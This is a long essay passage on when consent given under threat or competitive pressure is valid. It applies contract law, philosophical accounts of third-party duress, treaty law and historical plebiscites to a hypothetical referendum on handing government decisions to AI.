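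British judges have set a high bar for finding that a threat invalidates consent in a business dispute. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel, a travel agency, sold almost nothing but flights to and from Pakistan, and the airline was the only company operating them. Several agents said that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline cut the agency's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice to end their contract. It was entitled to do both. The airline refused to let one of the agency's directors take away a draft of a new contract to get legal advice. Facing ruin, the agency signed the new contract, which gave up its claims.

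The UK Supreme Court upheld the contract because it did not consider the airline's pressure illegitimate, although nobody disputed that the threats had caused the agency to sign or that the agency had no reasonable alternative. Lord Hodge, for the majority, wrote that English courts had found duress in threats of lawful action in only two kinds of case. In one, somebody uses knowledge of a crime to extract a benefit. In the other, somebody facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to put the claimant in a weak position and makes him drop the claim.

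In a case known as *The Cenk K*, shipowners promised a ship to some scrap metal exporters but hired it out to someone else. They assured the exporters that they would provide a substitute and pay full compensation, so the exporters didn't look for another ship. When it was too late to find one, the owners refused to supply the substitute unless the exporters gave up their claims.

Kiener and Patterson think courts are wrong to find duress only when the victim had no reasonable alternative. They imagine a manufacturer that urgently needs a machine part to meet a deadline, and a regular supplier that demands five times the usual price. Paying would be about as damaging as missing the deadline, so it would be reasonable to refuse. They still call this duress, because the supplier is exploiting an emergency. After *Times Travel*, an English judge might well call it hard bargaining, at least if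 the supplier hadn't caused the emergency and had never agreed to a price.

One proposal is to ask whether the party applying the pressure has behaved in a way that disqualifies it from relying on the other's consent. The answer depends on their relationship. Companies dealing with each other may bargain hard, since each expects the other to look after itself. A trustee is supposed to protect the person whose property he manages, so even mild pressure to accept a deal that benefits him can disqualify him.

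A government that asks its own citizens for more power is much more like a trustee than an airline. The hospitals and the budget don't belong to the ministers, so they aren't theirs to bargain with. Having stayed within their legal powers and negotiated no harder than a business does would be a poor defence.

### Three versions of the referendum

American labour law limits what employers may say before workers vote on joining a union. Employers often tell them that it will lead to job losses. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that an employer may predict a union's effects if the prediction rests on objective fact and concerns probable consequences beyond the employer's control, but may not threaten reprisals. In *National Labor Relations Board v. C. J. Pearson Co.* (1969), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, took this to mean that a prediction is improper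 if the employer is threatening to inflict harm deliberately or is calling some outside harm likely without any evidence.

Suppose first that the ministers truthfully tell voters that the current forecasters give six hours' warning of a flood and the AI system would give nine, so a No vote will mean more ruined houses. They publish the evidence. This forecast may frighten voters, but it isn't duress, because the ministers add no penalty for voting No. A surgeon who honestly describes the effects of untreated appendicitis puts the same kind of pressure on a patient.

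If the ministers had dismissed half the forecasters the year before to make the comparison look worse, they would instead be in much the same position as the shipowners, or as Zimmerman's employer with his ban on boats. Like the man in Warning, they also couldn't turn a threat into a forecast by predicting their own behaviour. The Gissel rule lets an employer report a decision it has already made to close a plant if the union wins. Extending that exception to ministers would be a bad idea, since deciding on a punishment before the vote doesn't make it any less of a punishment.

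In the next version, the ministers say they will take hospital funding away from any district that votes No. Some of the woman's neighbours vote Yes only to keep their hospital. They have a legitimate complaint about their incentives, because hospital funding should depend on how ill people are, not on how they vote. The case meets all three of Dougherty's conditions, so these neighbours have not validly consented.

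The verdict could change if a developer made the threat. Suppose the company that built the system says it will cancel a planned data centre with 2,000 jobs if voters refuse. If it never promised to build the data centre, the case is like Boycott, and the votes won by the threat are valid. Garnett would still find this regrettable, because he argues that being subject to another's will can make a person's life worse even when nobody's rights are violated. A town that depends on one company's goodwill is in roughly that situation. But if the company already runs the country's ambulance dispatch under contract and threatens to switch it off, it is doing what the supplier did in *Austin*. If voters gave it the budget to keep the ambulances running, their consent would not be valid.

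The hardest version involves a loss that the ministers have a duty to prevent. The river walls have been crumbling for ten years, and the ministers say they will repair them only if the country votes Yes. This is an offer compared with what would otherwise happen, since the walls would have kept crumbling. But it is a threat compared with what should happen, like the pharmacist's demand for a kickback for free medicine. The comparison with what should happen has to decide the case, because otherwise a government could neglect people's safety for a decade and then demand more power in return for restoring it. The same goes for police protection or disaster relief.

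People disagree about how high a river wall the state owes them. If the walls were already sound and the ministers promised to raise them with money the AI system would save, that would probably be an offer. If they said the treasury could afford the walls or the present budget office, but not both, they would be making a forecast, and voters would need to see the accounts before believing it.

People who voted under a threat can still give valid consent later. In contract law, a victim of duress can usually cancel the agreement or affirm it once the pressure has gone. The ministers could repair the walls, guarantee the hospitals' funding and hold the referendum again. A second Yes could then give them valid permission, provided the system could still be switched off if the answer was No.

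## When the pressure comes from rival countries and companies

In the example referendum, ministers tell voters that a rival state has already handed its budget and emergency response to AI. Suppose many Yes voters would have preferred human decision-makers and chose the AI system only because they feared the rival would otherwise overtake their country. The pressure on these voters came from a foreign government that may not have wanted them to vote Yes, and nobody at home threatened them.

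### The race argument

Companies and officials already use a similar argument about how fast to develop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress but also warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, think the rivalry has become an excuse. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they call "If we slow down, China wins" the main argument that American labs and officials use against binding regulation. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

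Applied to a handoff, the argument runs like this:

1. The rival's AI systems make some decisions faster or better than our officials can.
2. If the rival uses them and we don't, it will gain power over us.
3. We would be better off under our own AI than under the rival's power.
4. So we should hand those decisions over.

If the premises are true, voting Yes is prudent, but that doesn't settle whether the vote gives the ministers any permission. Giving a wallet to an armed robber is also prudent, and the robber still has no right to the money. The ministers' case is harder to judge than the robber's because the threat comes from rival countries and companies, not from the ministers.

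### The puzzle of third-party duress

Third-party duress is duress from someone other than the person who receives the consent. In some cases, whether duress invalidates consent clearly depends on who applies it. It shouldn't if duress invalidates consent by spoiling a person's decision.

In Dougherty's Crockery Dilemma, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The woman asks the bystander, who can't stop the bully, to smash the teapot. He doesn't wrong her by smashing it, so her consent must have released him from his duty to leave it alone.

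In the thought experiment Third-Party Acquiescence, a bully threatens to smash a woman's glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. She asks, and the stranger knows that asking is enough to save the glasses. If he then pinches her, he wrongs her, so her consent was invalid.

Millum has a similar pair of cases. In Cash Transfer, someone threatens to beat a woman up unless she gives another man $500. He puts the money in his mattress, and once she has escaped the threat, she asks for it back. He ought to return it. In Tattoo, she will be beaten unless she gets a tattoo at a particular parlour. The tattooist has no interest in doing it and no other way to help. She explains the situation and says she would rather have the tattoo than the beating, and it seems he may go ahead.

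The woman needs the teapot smashed and the tattoo done, but she doesn't need the pinch. A referendum could resemble either case. If a rival's cyberattacks come too fast for human officials to handle, a Yes vote helps only if somebody switches the system on. But suppose a powerful ally will withdraw its troops unless voters approve the system, and doesn't care whether anyone uses it. Ministers who knew this would have no right to switch the system on just because people had voted to keep the troops.

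### Six accounts of the recipient's position

Millum thinks the consent is invalid in both of his cases. Consent is valid only if the person with the right to decide makes the decision herself, and the coercer has left her only one option she can reasonably take. Even so, the recipient may sometimes act on invalid consent. He may do so if and only if doing so is a reasonable joint decision, meaning one the two of them would reach if each took the other's viewpoint as seriously as their own.

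In Millum's example, a woman must sell her bike for $100 to avoid a beating. The possible buyer needs a bike to get to work and can't afford to give $100 away. She would rather be given the money than sell the bike, but would rather sell it than be beaten. He would rather buy the bike than leave her to the beating, but would rather leave her to it than give her the money. Since she can't reasonably accept the beating and he can't reasonably give her the money, he may buy the bike. If he could easily spare the money, and she would prefer the gift, he could not take advantage of the threat to get her bike.

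Dougherty says instead that some consent under third-party duress is valid. His Authorization Principle, an exception to the Complaint Principle, makes consent valid when the person sincerely authorises the recipient to act as an extension of her own agency, in circumstances beyond the recipient's control. One test is whether she would still want the act if she could steer his behaviour. The woman with the teapot would still have the bystander smash it, but the woman with the glasses would have the stranger leave her alone. If the recipient were making the threat, the person consenting would have him drop it, so the exception never helps someone who applies the pressure.

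In *Consenting Under Coercion*, Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) ask why consent under duress should need a sincere request when ordinary consent doesn't. For example, a man who coldly answers "If you must" when a visitor asks to come in has consented to her entering, though he would rather she stayed out.

Gerver (2021) argues in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* that a person's consent is valid if the options she chooses from include every one the recipient of her consent has a duty to offer, and no autonomy-reducing option he has a duty not to offer. For example, if someone threatens her into getting a tattoo and the tattooist could easily get the threat withdrawn, he would owe her that option. Bajaj and Tomlin see a problem in cases where saying yes is enough to end the threat. If the recipient promises not to act on her consent, he has offered her everything he should, so her consent seems valid,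 but only while he doesn't act on it. They compare this to lending someone a car on Tuesday on condition that he doesn't borrow it on Tuesday.

Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, distinguishes consent that a recipient obtains by coercion, which is invalid, from consent that coercion merely motivates, which is valid. A recipient obtains consent by coercion in any of three ways:

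- He exerts the coercion, alone or with others.
- He exploits it to get something the coercer never demanded. Kiener's example is a tattooist who charges five times the usual price because he knows the customer is desperate.
- He helps it succeed by withholding a way out that would not cost him or others too much. Here the example is a tattooist whose fan is making the threat, and who could end it with a phone call but won't.

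Ignorance doesn't always excuse the recipient. Kiener describes a surgeon who should have noticed that a kidney donor's uncle was coercing her and could have given her a confidential way out. Her consent is invalid even though the surgeon didn't know about the threat. But recipients don't have to make great sacrifices. If the tattooist could do a smaller, less painful tattoo only by suffering serious injury, he may offer the larger one. Dougherty's principle doesn't cover this case, because a woman who could steer the tattooist would choose the smaller tattoo.

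*Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch 2024) starts with a man who hires a bodyguard because someone has threatened to beat him up. The man plainly owes the bodyguard his fee, even though he would never have hired him without the threat. Enoch explains that people always consent to one thing rather than another. The man agreed to pay rather than go unprotected, but not to pay rather than live free of threats.

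The right comparison depends on what the man is entitled to, and from whom. He has a right against the thug not to be threatened, so the thug can't escape a claim for the bodyguard's fee by saying that the man agreed to pay it. He has no such right against the bodyguard, who may treat the threat as part of the background, like a natural disaster. But if the bodyguard is "in cahoots" with the thug, the man has the same right against both of them, and his consent to the fee is invalid.

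Bajaj and Tomlin take a middle position. They think consent given under severe coercion is at most partly valid. It weakens the recipient's duty not to act but doesn't remove it, so he needs a further strong reason to act. In one of their cases, a man will kill a woman unless she has sex with someone else. In another, she only has to agree to the sex to save her life. Saving her life can outweigh the recipient's weakened duty in the first case, but not in the second, where her agreement is enough to save her. Even in the first case, they say, the recipient wrongs her and should feel remorse. They compare this to a just war in which an army permissibly kills civilians but still infringes their rights.

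The table gives each view's verdict when the recipient knows about the threat and can do nothing reasonable to stop it.

| View | Only the act averts the harm | Saying yes is enough | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millum | Invalid, but he may act | Invalid, and he may not act | Whether acting is a reasonable joint decision |
| Dougherty | Valid | Invalid | Whether she sincerely authorises the act |
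| Gerver | Valid | Invalid | Whether he offers every option he owes her |
| Kiener | Valid | Invalid | Whether he exerts, exploits or assists the coercion |
| Enoch | Valid | Invalid for the comparison that counts | What she is entitled to from him |
| Bajaj and Tomlin | Partly valid, and he may act | Partly valid, but he may not act | Whether he has a strong further reason |

The philosophers agree about what the recipient may do but disagree about why. Kiener objects that Millum's joint decision has all the effects of valid consent, including releasing the recipient from his duty, so there is little point in calling it something else.

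The label matters more for a government than for a tattooist. Ministers with only a good excuse for acting in an emergency may switch on a defence system, but the excuse doesn't oblige residents to obey it or pay for it. Enoch's bodyguard example helps the ministers most, because the man's agreement does create a debt.

### Who controls the race

Dougherty requires the pressure to be beyond the recipient's control, and most of the other views include some version of this condition. AI companies often describe the race as beyond their control, which is partly true.

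Dougherty judges control at the time a person acts. In his Warning case, a man foresees that he will smash a woman's glasses. He may be unable today to restrain his future self, but he will be in control when he smashes them, so the violence counts as within his control. Similarly, an AI company that expects to give in to competition and accelerate next year can't treat that acceleration as outside its control.

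Anthropic has recently shown that a company can slow itself down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay is to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so that Anthropic can improve security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted it. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

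In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". It will probably have little effect on the race as a whole, because Anthropic's competitors are close and can keep going.

Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits using the AI Futures Project's model. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes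 pacing might provide.

Each company can truthfully say that it can't end the race alone. But the companies and governments could end it together, because the race consists of their own actions.

Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and they chase hares only when they stop trusting one another. In Landemore and Tang's version, the stag is AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

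Suppose, for illustration, that a share of the stag is worth four hares and an abandoned hunter gets nothing. A hunter who wants the best average result should stay if there is more than a 25% chance that everyone else will. A single partner would therefore have to be just over 25% likely to stay, while each of five partners who decide independently would have to be about 76% likely. If an abandoned hunter instead lost the equivalent of four hares, he would need to be more than 62.5% sure of even a single partner. Fear of a catastrophic defeat therefore makes cooperation harder, although sharing the stag is still the best result for everyone.

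In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, so trust doesn't help. Landemore and Tang think AI is different because a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. But a government that expects the first superintelligence to give it lasting dominance, and isn't very worried about losing control of the AI, might prefer to race even if it completely trusted its rival to wait.

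If they are right, the rivals need assurance rather than force. Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness all sides believe, and they propose a global citizens' assembly as that witness. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators the labs bring in, using risk thresholds the labs define, could reassure a rival government.

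Judging control for one developer and judging it for all of them together both seem to give the wrong result. If developers are judged separately, every company passes by pointing to pressure from the others, even though they jointly create that pressure. If they are judged together, a company fails because of competitors it can't command, however hard it has tried to slow them down.

A fairer test is whether each recipient has done its own part. Kiener's tattooist has to make the phone call. In the AI race, nobody knows whether rivals will respond, but a company can still offer to slow down if others do, accept inspectors its rivals trust, and support rules that would bind it and everyone else. If it does all this and its rivals keep racing, the remaining pressure is beyond its control. If it lobbies against such rules, it helps sustain the pressure it cites.

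Enoch mentions a bodyguard who isn't working with the thug but does little to stop the threats, because they are good for business. He treats this as a borderline case, in which consent may be valid to some degree. A company that sells AI systems to governments frightened of other governments' AI systems is in a similar position.

Governments have less excuse than companies for blaming competition, at least when it is domestic, because a single law can slow every developer in the country. They have less control over a foreign state, but they can negotiate with it. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to get a deal. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race,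 and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

A reader can agree with the order of steps in Lifland's plan without accepting all of it, because a government doesn't know that the race is beyond its control until it has made a serious offer.

### Threats, competition and circumstances

Voters can mean several things when they say that a rival forced their hand. Suppose the rival demands some islands and threatens to shut down the country's power grid if it doesn't get them. Its AI-directed attacks come faster than human officials can respond. The rival is wronging everyone in the country, but it isn't demanding that they hand decisions to AI, and would much prefer that they didn't. So the case is more like hiring a bodyguard than getting the tattoo. The voters can validly agree to hand decisions to AI for protection, unless their own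 government is partly responsible for the threat.

Suppose instead that the rival has no plans to take the islands, but its AI-run ports and tax offices work so well that shipping companies move there. People in the example country lose their jobs, which may hurt them more than a week without electricity would. But they had no right to keep those customers, so they have no more legitimate complaint against the rival than the nightclub owner had against a customer who threatened to stop coming. If they vote for an AI budget to win the shipping companies back, their fear of competition doesn't invalidate their consent.

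Some pressure to hand decisions to AI comes from no one in particular. If AI systems in dozens of countries traded in the same markets, a financial crisis might unfold in minutes, too quickly for a human finance minister to respond. That would press voters to hand the minister's decisions to AI, even though no one had attached a penalty to voting No. Dougherty leaves open whether this kind of pressure undermines consent, but suggests asking which parts of their social surroundings people must accept when they consent, and which they can still complain about.

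Enoch's discussion of sweatshops suggests an answer. The workers may validly consent to a terrible job rather than unemployment, but they never consented to it rather than a somewhat fairer economy. The more closely a buyer works with the system that leaves them no better choice, the less their consent excuses him. A government that helped to build the automated markets and opposed every attempt to slow them down would be like the worst of these buyers. A small country that only has to live with those markets could treat them largely as a circumstance outside its control.

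Voters rarely know what the rival will do. They face a risk of attack or decline rather than a stated penalty. Dougherty notes in a separate paper that most writing about coerced consent assumes people know what will follow if they refuse. In his paper on duress he suggests, provisionally, that consent is invalid if someone reasonably but wrongly believes she will suffer a penalty for refusing, even if the recipient of her consent isn't responsible for her mistake. He is less sure about unreasonable beliefs. Ministers who exaggerate the danger are in a worse position, because part of the pressure comes from them if they tell voters that the rival has handed over the whole state when they know it has only tried its system in one province.

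### Two countries that vote Yes

The race argument is most convincing for a small country that has no AI industry and did nothing to start the race. Suppose its ministers offered the rival a mutual limit with inspections, and the rival refused. The attacks on its power grid are real, and human officials can't stop them. Voters know this, and most would rather have an AI defence system than none.

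Declaring their consent invalid would leave them undefended against the rival, or leave the ministers to act without permission. A threatened country would lose the power to authorise its own defence just when it needed one. Enoch's broader worry is that unjust background conditions are everywhere. If an injustice committed by someone else always invalidated consent, almost no consent in the real world would be valid. Under all six views, these ministers are allowed to switch the system on.

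The argument is much weaker in a large country whose companies lead the race. Its government could slow them all down, but it has never tried to, or offered the rival a deal. Whenever anyone proposes regulation, officials reply that the rival would win. Voters in the rival country hear the same thing about this one, so each government creates the pressure that the other cites.

Voters in the large country have a strong claim against their own ministers to a serious attempt at a mutual slowdown. They may have chosen handoff over defeat, but nobody asked them to choose between handoff and that attempt. If their claim is good, the second choice is the one that matters on Enoch's view, and they have not consented. Kiener would agree if the attempt had a real chance of working without demanding too much, because the ministers withheld a way out. The companies have no better grounds for relying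 on the vote. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that they never asked the public whether it wanted their systems. It is right that using a chatbot is not the same as approving a race, though the piece is a polemic and guesses freely at the executives' motives.

Handing decisions to AI also might not help. Giving up control makes sense only if it prevents a greater loss. If both countries give their decisions to AI, neither may gain on the other, and each public will have given up control for nothing. This doubt is weaker for purely defensive systems, since one that blocks attacks on a power grid is useful whether or not the rival has one too.

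The example country lies between these two, and the answer depends on the part of its ballot. A rival's AI doesn't make the river rise faster, so the race gives no reason to automate flood warnings, though it might justify a system that protects the floodgates from hacking. A budget takes months to prepare, so it is hard to see why an attack that lasts seconds would require an AI to set the pension age. Ministers who use fear of such an attack to win control of the budget as well are taking unfair advantage, like the tattooist who charges five times the price.

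The missing end date also goes further than the threat requires. Enoch thinks that someone who knowingly receives money because of another person's threat should keep it safe and return it when the danger has passed, if doing so isn't burdensome. Ministers who receive emergency powers because of a rival should likewise give them back once the danger is over. Voters who agreed to an AI defence while the rival was attacking their power grid did not agree to keep it after the attacks had stopped for good.

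## Votes and treaties made under threat

Countries have also signed treaties under threat. For most of its history, international law treated these treaties as binding, even if an army was waiting at the border during the signing.

### Hobbes and the peace treaty

In *Leviathan*, the 17th-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that agreements made out of fear are binding where there is no government to rule otherwise. A man who promises an enemy a ransom for his life must pay it, because he got his life in return. A weak prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. Even within a state, a promise to pay a thief is binding until the civil law cancels it.

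Hobbes thought that all government rests on fear. In the chapter *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he says that people choose a ruler because they fear one another and submit to a conqueror because they fear him. If fear made agreements void, he argues, nobody would have a duty to obey any government.

People who set up a government because they fear one another turn to a third party for protection, while people who submit to a conqueror give in to the one threatening them. The comparison hides this difference, and Hobbes can't appeal to it because he thinks nothing is unjust where there is no common power. On his view, the enemy was free to kill his prisoner, so sparing him counts as a favour that merits something in return. That reasoning doesn't apply to voters in a working state, who are already owed certain things.

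The 18th-century Swiss jurist Vattel gave a better argument for Hobbes's example of the weak prince. If countries could escape a peace treaty by pleading fear, no such treaty would be secure, because nearly every loser could use the excuse. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) quotes another jurist of the time, Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who argued that a state that couldn't rely on its enemy's promises could get a solid peace only by destroying the enemy completely. A rule that let the losers of wars out of these treaties might therefore get them killed, even though it was meant to protect them.

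Vattel made an exception for terms so oppressive that they don't deserve to be called peace. He thought that if Montezuma had gained his freedom from Cortés by accepting Spanish garrisons and paying an immense tribute, he would still have been justified in driving the Spanish out at the first good opportunity. Vattel knew countries would abuse this exception, but preferred that to letting usurpers keep their gains for good.

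The peace treaty argument shows why it can be useful to hold people to a coerced promise, but it doesn't show that they gave valid consent. It also has little force in the example referendum, because the ministers aren't an enemy army that would resume fighting if voters went back on their word.

### Treaties after 1945

The old rule made sense only while war was a lawful way to settle disputes. A 1928 pact, which 62 countries eventually ratified, outlawed war for that purpose. According to Rasmussen, when Japan seized Manchuria three years later, the United States refused to recognise the change, and the League of Nations told its members not to recognise treaties obtained by such means.

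The modern rule is Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969. It makes a treaty void if someone procured it by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the United Nations Charter (FCDO, 1980). The article does not apply to lawful force, and the convention does not rule out imposing obligations on an aggressor.

The convention treats force more severely than fraud. A state that discovers a fraud can lose its right to complain by carrying on as if the treaty were valid, but a state that signed under unlawful force can't lose it this way. The whole of a coerced treaty is also void, including any acceptable parts.

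The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, which the convention's negotiators worked from, explain why a treaty made under threat is void from the start, not only once the victim objects. When the threat has gone, the victim can decide as the other state's legal equal whether it wants the same terms, and if it does, it is in effect making a new treaty. This rule is stricter than the one in contract law, which lets a victim of duress affirm the original agreement, and it would be a good rule for referendums. After a vote under threat, the government would restore the old arrangement and hold another vote, so that voters wouldn't have to campaign to remove a system that was already running.

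Some members of the Commission wanted Article 52 to cover other kinds of pressure, such as a threat "to strangle the economy of a country". The Commission defined coercion by reference to force that violates the Charter, and left the exact scope to later practice. The conference that adopted the convention also adopted a declaration, which the United Nations (1969) circulated to governments. The declaration "solemnly condemns" military, political or economic pressure used to coerce a state into a treaty. But it doesn't make the resulting treaty void, and Just Security describes it as non-binding.

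A country that signs a trade deal to avoid ruin may therefore have suffered a condemned kind of pressure and still be bound. Opinio Juris' *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (2026) discusses recent trade agreements in which the weaker side may also be unable in practice to challenge the stronger side's measures, for instance at the World Trade Organization. The line between force and economic pressure is too crude as a moral test, since a blocked currency can hurt people more than a border skirmish, but it is easier to defend as a legal rule. Most trade negotiations involve some threat to withhold something, so a rule against all such threats would leave few agreements valid.

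Third-party duress is also a problem for treaties. The convention's article on fraud requires fraud by another negotiating state, but Article 52 doesn't specify who must have used the force. Just Security considers whether Article 52 could apply to a minerals agreement between Ukraine and the United States, even though Russia was the invader. If the United States only took advantage of the invasion, it would resemble Kiener's overcharging tattooist.

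Nobody has used Article 52 to invalidate a peace treaty, according to *Red lines in a grey zone*, an EJIL: Talk! post about a possible settlement between Russia and Ukraine. Lawyers disagree about what "procured" means. On a broad reading, a treaty is void if unlawful force significantly influenced its conclusion, while a strict reading requires that the force left the victim unable to refuse to sign. The post leans towards the strict reading and argues that Ukraine could validly make concessions if it had a meaningful part in setting the terms and could still refuse them. It also warns against treating bad terms as sufficient proof of coercion, because that reasoning is circular.

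Rasmussen disagrees, arguing that Article 52 invalidates any treaty that transfers territory from a victim to its aggressor. An agreement would more likely be lawful if it followed a lasting ceasefire or Security Council approval. *Peace Treaties in the Shadow of Force* similarly finds that a gap between the armistice and the treaty, and the use of mediators and guarantors, help "neutralize" coercion in practice. Opinio Juris' *Bombs for Bargains* (2026), on a possible agreement between Iran and the United States, says it is difficult to determine when pressure legally becomes coercion.

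The strict reading would be a poor standard for referendums. The argument for it is that a country that can't make a binding peace may have to keep fighting. But a government that wants an AI system to set its budget can usually wait until the threat has passed before holding a vote.

### Germany, 1933

On 23 March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. It let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution.

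The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act under threat in March 1933, though the procedure looked proper. Amending the constitution required two-thirds of the deputies to be present and two-thirds of those present to agree. The government had suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire in February, and all 81 Communist deputies were in custody, in hiding or abroad, as were many of the 26 Social Democrats who missed the vote. Nazi paramilitaries lined the building. The Reichstag had also changed its rules to count deputies absent without an accepted excuse as present, so opponents could not block the vote by staying away.

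The arrests alone didn't decide the result. The Yes side had about 444 votes, and 432 would have been enough even if all 647 Reichstag members had attended and every missing deputy had voted No. Without the Catholic Centre Party's 73 deputies, the Yes side would have had only about 371. Those deputies had heard Hitler promise to respect the churches and the constitutional institutions, and they had seen what was happening to his opponents, but nobody can say how much each influenced them.

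The act was supposed to leave the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber representing the German states, in place as institutions. But by July 1933 the Nazis were the only legal party, and in February 1934 the government abolished the Reichsrat. The act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, but the regime kept extending it.

In 1957 West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described the Enabling Act as a stage in the revolutionary founding of Nazi rule. But it accepted that the act had in fact created a new distribution of powers and that the regime's 1933 treaty with the Vatican was validly concluded. Like the old law of peace treaties, the judgment upheld some of the consequences without approving of how they came about.

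### Austria, 1938

Austria's chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, announced on 9 March 1938 that the country would vote on its independence four days later. The planned vote was itself far from fair, since Schuschnigg ran an authoritarian state and gave voters almost no notice. Hitler forced him to cancel it. German troops crossed the border on 12 March, and a law annexing Austria followed the next day. Rasmussen notes that the Reich concluded the negotiations when its troops were already inside the country.

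The Nazis then held their own plebiscite on 10 April. Officially, 99.7% of Austrian voters approved the annexation, and fewer than 12,000 people voted No. The authorities had excluded Jews and many political opponents, who together made up roughly 8% of the electorate. The regime controlled the campaign, and many people filled in their ballots in front of officials because using the booth looked suspicious.

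Many Austrians welcomed the annexation. Vienna's cardinal and Karl Renner, a leading Social Democrat, publicly supported a Yes vote. An honest vote might also have produced a Yes majority, but the plebiscite can't show whether it would have, because even voters who hated the annexation had every reason to vote Yes. Reversing the annexation after a No majority would also have required removing the German army. In 1943 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union declared that they regarded the annexation as null and void.

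### West Papua, 1969

The Netherlands kept western New Guinea when Indonesia became independent. Under a 1962 agreement, the territory passed to the United Nations and then, in May 1963, to Indonesia. The agreement promised the Papuans an act of self-determination in which all adults could take part, "in accordance with international practice".

Indonesia argued that the terrain and the population's lack of political experience made a general vote impractical. The UN's representative, Fernando Ortiz Sanz, suggested individual voting at least in the towns, but Indonesia refused. In July and August 1969, it consulted eight assemblies with 1,026 members, from a population of about 800,000. The assemblies chose to remain part of Indonesia without a dissenting vote.

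The UN's small team observed the selection of only about a fifth of the members. Ortiz Sanz reported reservations about political freedom and said that the administration had kept tight control over the population. He concluded that an act of free choice had taken place in accordance with "Indonesian practice", which was not what the agreement had promised. The General Assembly took note of his report by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions.

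Chakravarthi Narasimhan, who had been a senior UN official at the time, called the process a "whitewash" in 2001 and said the mood at the UN had been to get rid of the problem quickly. Outside observers had plenty of evidence that something was wrong but little wish to act on it. Indonesia still governs the territory.

### Greece, 2015

On 27 June 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum for 5 July on the terms Greece's creditors had set for further lending. The European Central Bank refused to raise its limit on emergency lending to Greek banks. The government closed the banks and restricted cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Several European politicians warned that a No vote could take Greece out of the euro.

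Voters refused anyway, by 61.3% to 38.7%, on a turnout of 62.5%. Eight days later Tsipras accepted terms that were similar and in some respects harsher, in return for new loans of up to €86 billion. Yanis Varoufakis, who had resigned as finance minister after the vote, compared the deal to the Treaty of Versailles.

This pressure was much less clearly illegitimate than the pressure in the other cases. Other countries had no general duty to lend Greece more money, so their refusal resembles the nightclub customer's boycott. The central bank is harder to excuse because it was also Greece's central bank and had responsibilities towards Greek depositors. Its defenders replied that it couldn't keep lending to banks that might be insolvent.

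In Tsipras's defence, the offer on the ballot had expired before the vote, and polls found that most Greeks wanted to keep the euro. By voting No, Greeks told him to reject one offer, but not what to do if the next was no better. In August he resigned and called an election for 20 September. The new deal was public by then, and his party won again with 35% of the vote. That gave him a mandate to govern, but it couldn't change the result of the July referendum.

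### Four tests for the example referendum

These cases suggest four tests for a vote under pressure, which don't require anyone to read voters' minds.

| Vote | Could opponents campaign? | Was refusal a live option? | Did those in power respect the result? | Could outsiders check the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | No | Only at serious personal risk | They broke the limits of the power they won | They could check the count, but not protect deputies |
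| Austria, 1938 | No | No, the annexation had already happened | A No was never going to count | No |
| West Papua, 1969 | No | No, Indonesia was already in control | A No was never likely to count | Only partly, and the UN didn't act on what it saw |
| Greece, 2015 | Yes, for eight days | Yes, but voters couldn't require a better offer | No | Yes |

The example referendum does fairly well on the first test. Forty percent of voters chose No, which would be surprising in a country where opponents were afraid to speak. This doesn't prove that opponents felt safe, because the Social Democrats also voted against the Enabling Act, in a hall full of armed men. To pass the test, opponents of the AI system would need access to broadcasters, and civil servants would have to be able to criticise it without losing their jobs.

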